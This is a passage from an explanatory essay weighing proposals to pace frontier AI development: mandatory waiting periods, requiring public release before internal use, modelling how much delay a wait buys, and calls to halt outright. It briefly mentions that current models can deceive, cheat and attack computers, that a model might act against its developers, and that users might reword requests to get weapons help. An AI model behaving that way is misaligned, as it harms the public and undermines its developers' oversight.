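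Gonzales (2026) reported in *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold* that the two-week training pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment. Fortune (2026) called it the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, and noted that the framework had committed the company to a pause at the critical level. A pause like this can last as long as the repairs take, unlike a fixed wait. But OpenAI itself decided when the condition applied and when its safeguards were good enough to continue. A fixed wait leaves the company less to decide, though it may be too short for one model and needlessly long for another.

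### Making the model public during the wait

Patel likes Amodei's waiting period but would also bar companies from using a model to build its successor until the public has been able to use it for at least 90 days. He argues that this would help companies improve alignment, show the public and governments what AI can do, and keep one company from gaining too much power in secret. A week earlier, Brinton had similarly proposed that companies use only publicly released models for their internal research.

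The amendment supports the record premise, which is weak if the company waits in private. Williams and colleagues found that recent conversations are good evidence about common faults, and public use would supply millions of these conversations. During a private wait, the company has mainly its own tests and whatever its testers think to try.

The obvious objection is that the best internal models may be too dangerous to release, because a determined user who keeps rewording a request might eventually get help with a biological weapon. Patel replies that if a company's alignment and monitoring are too unreliable to prevent this, letting the model build its successor is even more dangerous. He would also let companies delay a release until their filters were ready, and let public models refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use them for that work.

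His reply is convincing about models that might act against their developers, but less so about models that obey. Suppose one person in a million wants to build a weapon, and filters stop 999 of every 1,000 attempts. Among 500 million users there are 500 such people, and if each tries 100 times, 50 attempts succeed. Among 2,000 employees there is probably nobody who would try. An obedient model could therefore be fairly safe inside the company and very dangerous outside it, even with good monitoring. Patel says a company must solve the problems of public release anyway before it lets a model build its successor, but filters that can withstand attempts by 500 million users seem to be an exception.

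The public version would also differ from the internal one. In Patel's example, Anthropic could use Mythos for internal research only if Fable, the guarded version, was available to the public. The record of Fable's public use would be much better than no evidence, but it would cover a model with safeguards that Anthropic's researchers may have switched off in Mythos. If Fable refuses to do AI research, the record would also contain few examples of the work Mythos is about to do.

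### How much time a wait buys

Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time to advance alignment. The proposed wait would probably add much less time. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the proposal in the latest model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The group defines superintelligence as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

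The delays are short because research continues during the wait with the best model that has already finished its own wait, which is only slightly worse than the newest one. The delays are still longer than the wait itself because each model arrives a little later than it would have, so it also starts helping to develop the next one later.

A much simpler model shows the mechanism. Let A be the capability of the newest model, and suppose that research proceeds at a speed proportional to the capability of the model that was newest *w* months ago. Then

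dA/dt = *k*A(*t* − *w*).

If A still grows exponentially at rate λ, then λ = *k*e^(−λ*w*). The table gives A's doubling time. The last column uses a nine-month wait, which the AI Futures Project has suggested.

| No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | Nine-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6.3 months | 7.3 months | 10.7 months |
| 3 months | 3.3 months | 4.2 months | 7.2 months |
| 1 month | 1.3 months | 2.0 months | 4.3 months |

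A 60-day wait adds a little over a month to each doubling, almost regardless of the pace. This hardly matters when a doubling takes six months, but it halves the speed when a doubling takes one month. That gives some support to Amodei's comparison of the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. But if only a few doublings separate today's models from superintelligence, the wait would delay it by only a few months in total. Delaying it by a year would require a much longer wait.

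The simple model assumes that AI does all the research. The AI Futures Project's model is more detailed but also makes debatable assumptions, such as that computing power grows on a fixed schedule and that AI's judgement about which experiments to run improves quickly. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) presents a variant in which AI improves much more slowly at judging whether a measured gain has any real value. That change alone delays the arrival of AI that outperforms top experts from June 2027 to February 2029. The 20-month difference is far larger than any delay from a 60-day wait, so the 126-day figure is best read as "some months".

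*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives similar estimates from the AI Futures Project. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. The estimates for the longer wait are generous, since they assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Even so, Lifland calls the 14 days "non-negligible" and sees value in practising the technique.

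Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called this very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). In Lifland's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is a little higher. Both could be right, because Anthropic may lose part of its lead while its researchers go on improving their methods, so that the later run starts from a better design.

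The time can still be useful. During the six-week delay, Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems. But six weeks is probably far too short to produce the missing theory of how models behave in new situations.

### Pacing or stopping

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait almost worthless. If six more generations of Claude separate us from an AI that Anthropic can no longer stop, which he calls optimistic, and nothing advances during each wait, the waits add up to 84 days. Gould and Bostock allow for progress during the waits and get less than half of that, though they count to a different milestone. Häggström compares Amodei to somebody driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometres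 an hour to 85, and writes that the driver should stop the car.

Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable. Authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits would be great, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He also thinks a pause would be more useful now than in 2023, when people proposed one. He saw little that researchers could do with a pause then, because the models were too weak to show the faults that mattered. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can study these faults directly.

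The AI Futures Project agrees with him about the danger but not about how long it will take to address. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so it would probably also take an international agreement. His group would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then push hard for a joint slowdown. If that failed and China raced ahead anyway, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing. The group's timetable makes the matter urgent. All the forecasters in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) expect AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress.

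Lifland's group also prefers limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research over blocking a model until its safeguards match its abilities. A computing limit directly restricts the size of each step, and inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge a safety case. But the limit wouldn't show whether the resulting model is safe, so all the testing would still be needed.

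Much of this dispute is about the third premise. If risk rises smoothly, a somewhat slower pace gives people more time at every point, and even four months is worth having, but slowing down a little only delays the harm if risk rises suddenly at a point no one can see coming. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that Amodei asserts, without much argument, that competent management and moderate caution can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate for superintelligence.

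### When a delay makes the next step larger

Slowing one part of the process while the rest continues can also make steps larger. One example is a release freeze, when a software company stops all updates after a failure. *The Freeze Paradox* (2026), a QCon San Francisco talk by two Netflix employees, warns that the accumulated changes reach users all at once when a freeze ends. During the freeze, security fixes are delayed and the chance to roll back earlier changes can pass.

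How a delay affects the size of each step depends on its design. Suppose a developer finishes a better model every month, each gaining about 2.5 points, which is close to Anthropic's recent pace. If each model is held for 60 days after it is finished, the researchers still receive one a month, two months late, and each step is still 2.5 points. If the company instead freezes all internal releases for six months and then releases only the newest model, the step is 15 points. The 60-day wait can also lead to larger steps if the testers are overworked. If they can examine only every third model, each step becomes 7.5 points.

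This is partly why Anna Wang would block only the use of a new model and let training continue. A ban on training would not stop people from finding better methods, and they could apply all of those methods at once when the ban ended. Developers would also have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing if each one delayed the next.

Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models, although it has also delayed the full internal deployment of one of them. If its internal models keep improving at the recent pace, a three-month pause would leave the public about seven points further behind. Customers would face a seven-point step when releases resumed, unless Anthropic released the intermediate versions one at a time and gave people time with each. Patel's or Brinton's rule would give the company a strong reason to do this, because its own researchers could not use the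 newer models until the public had them too.
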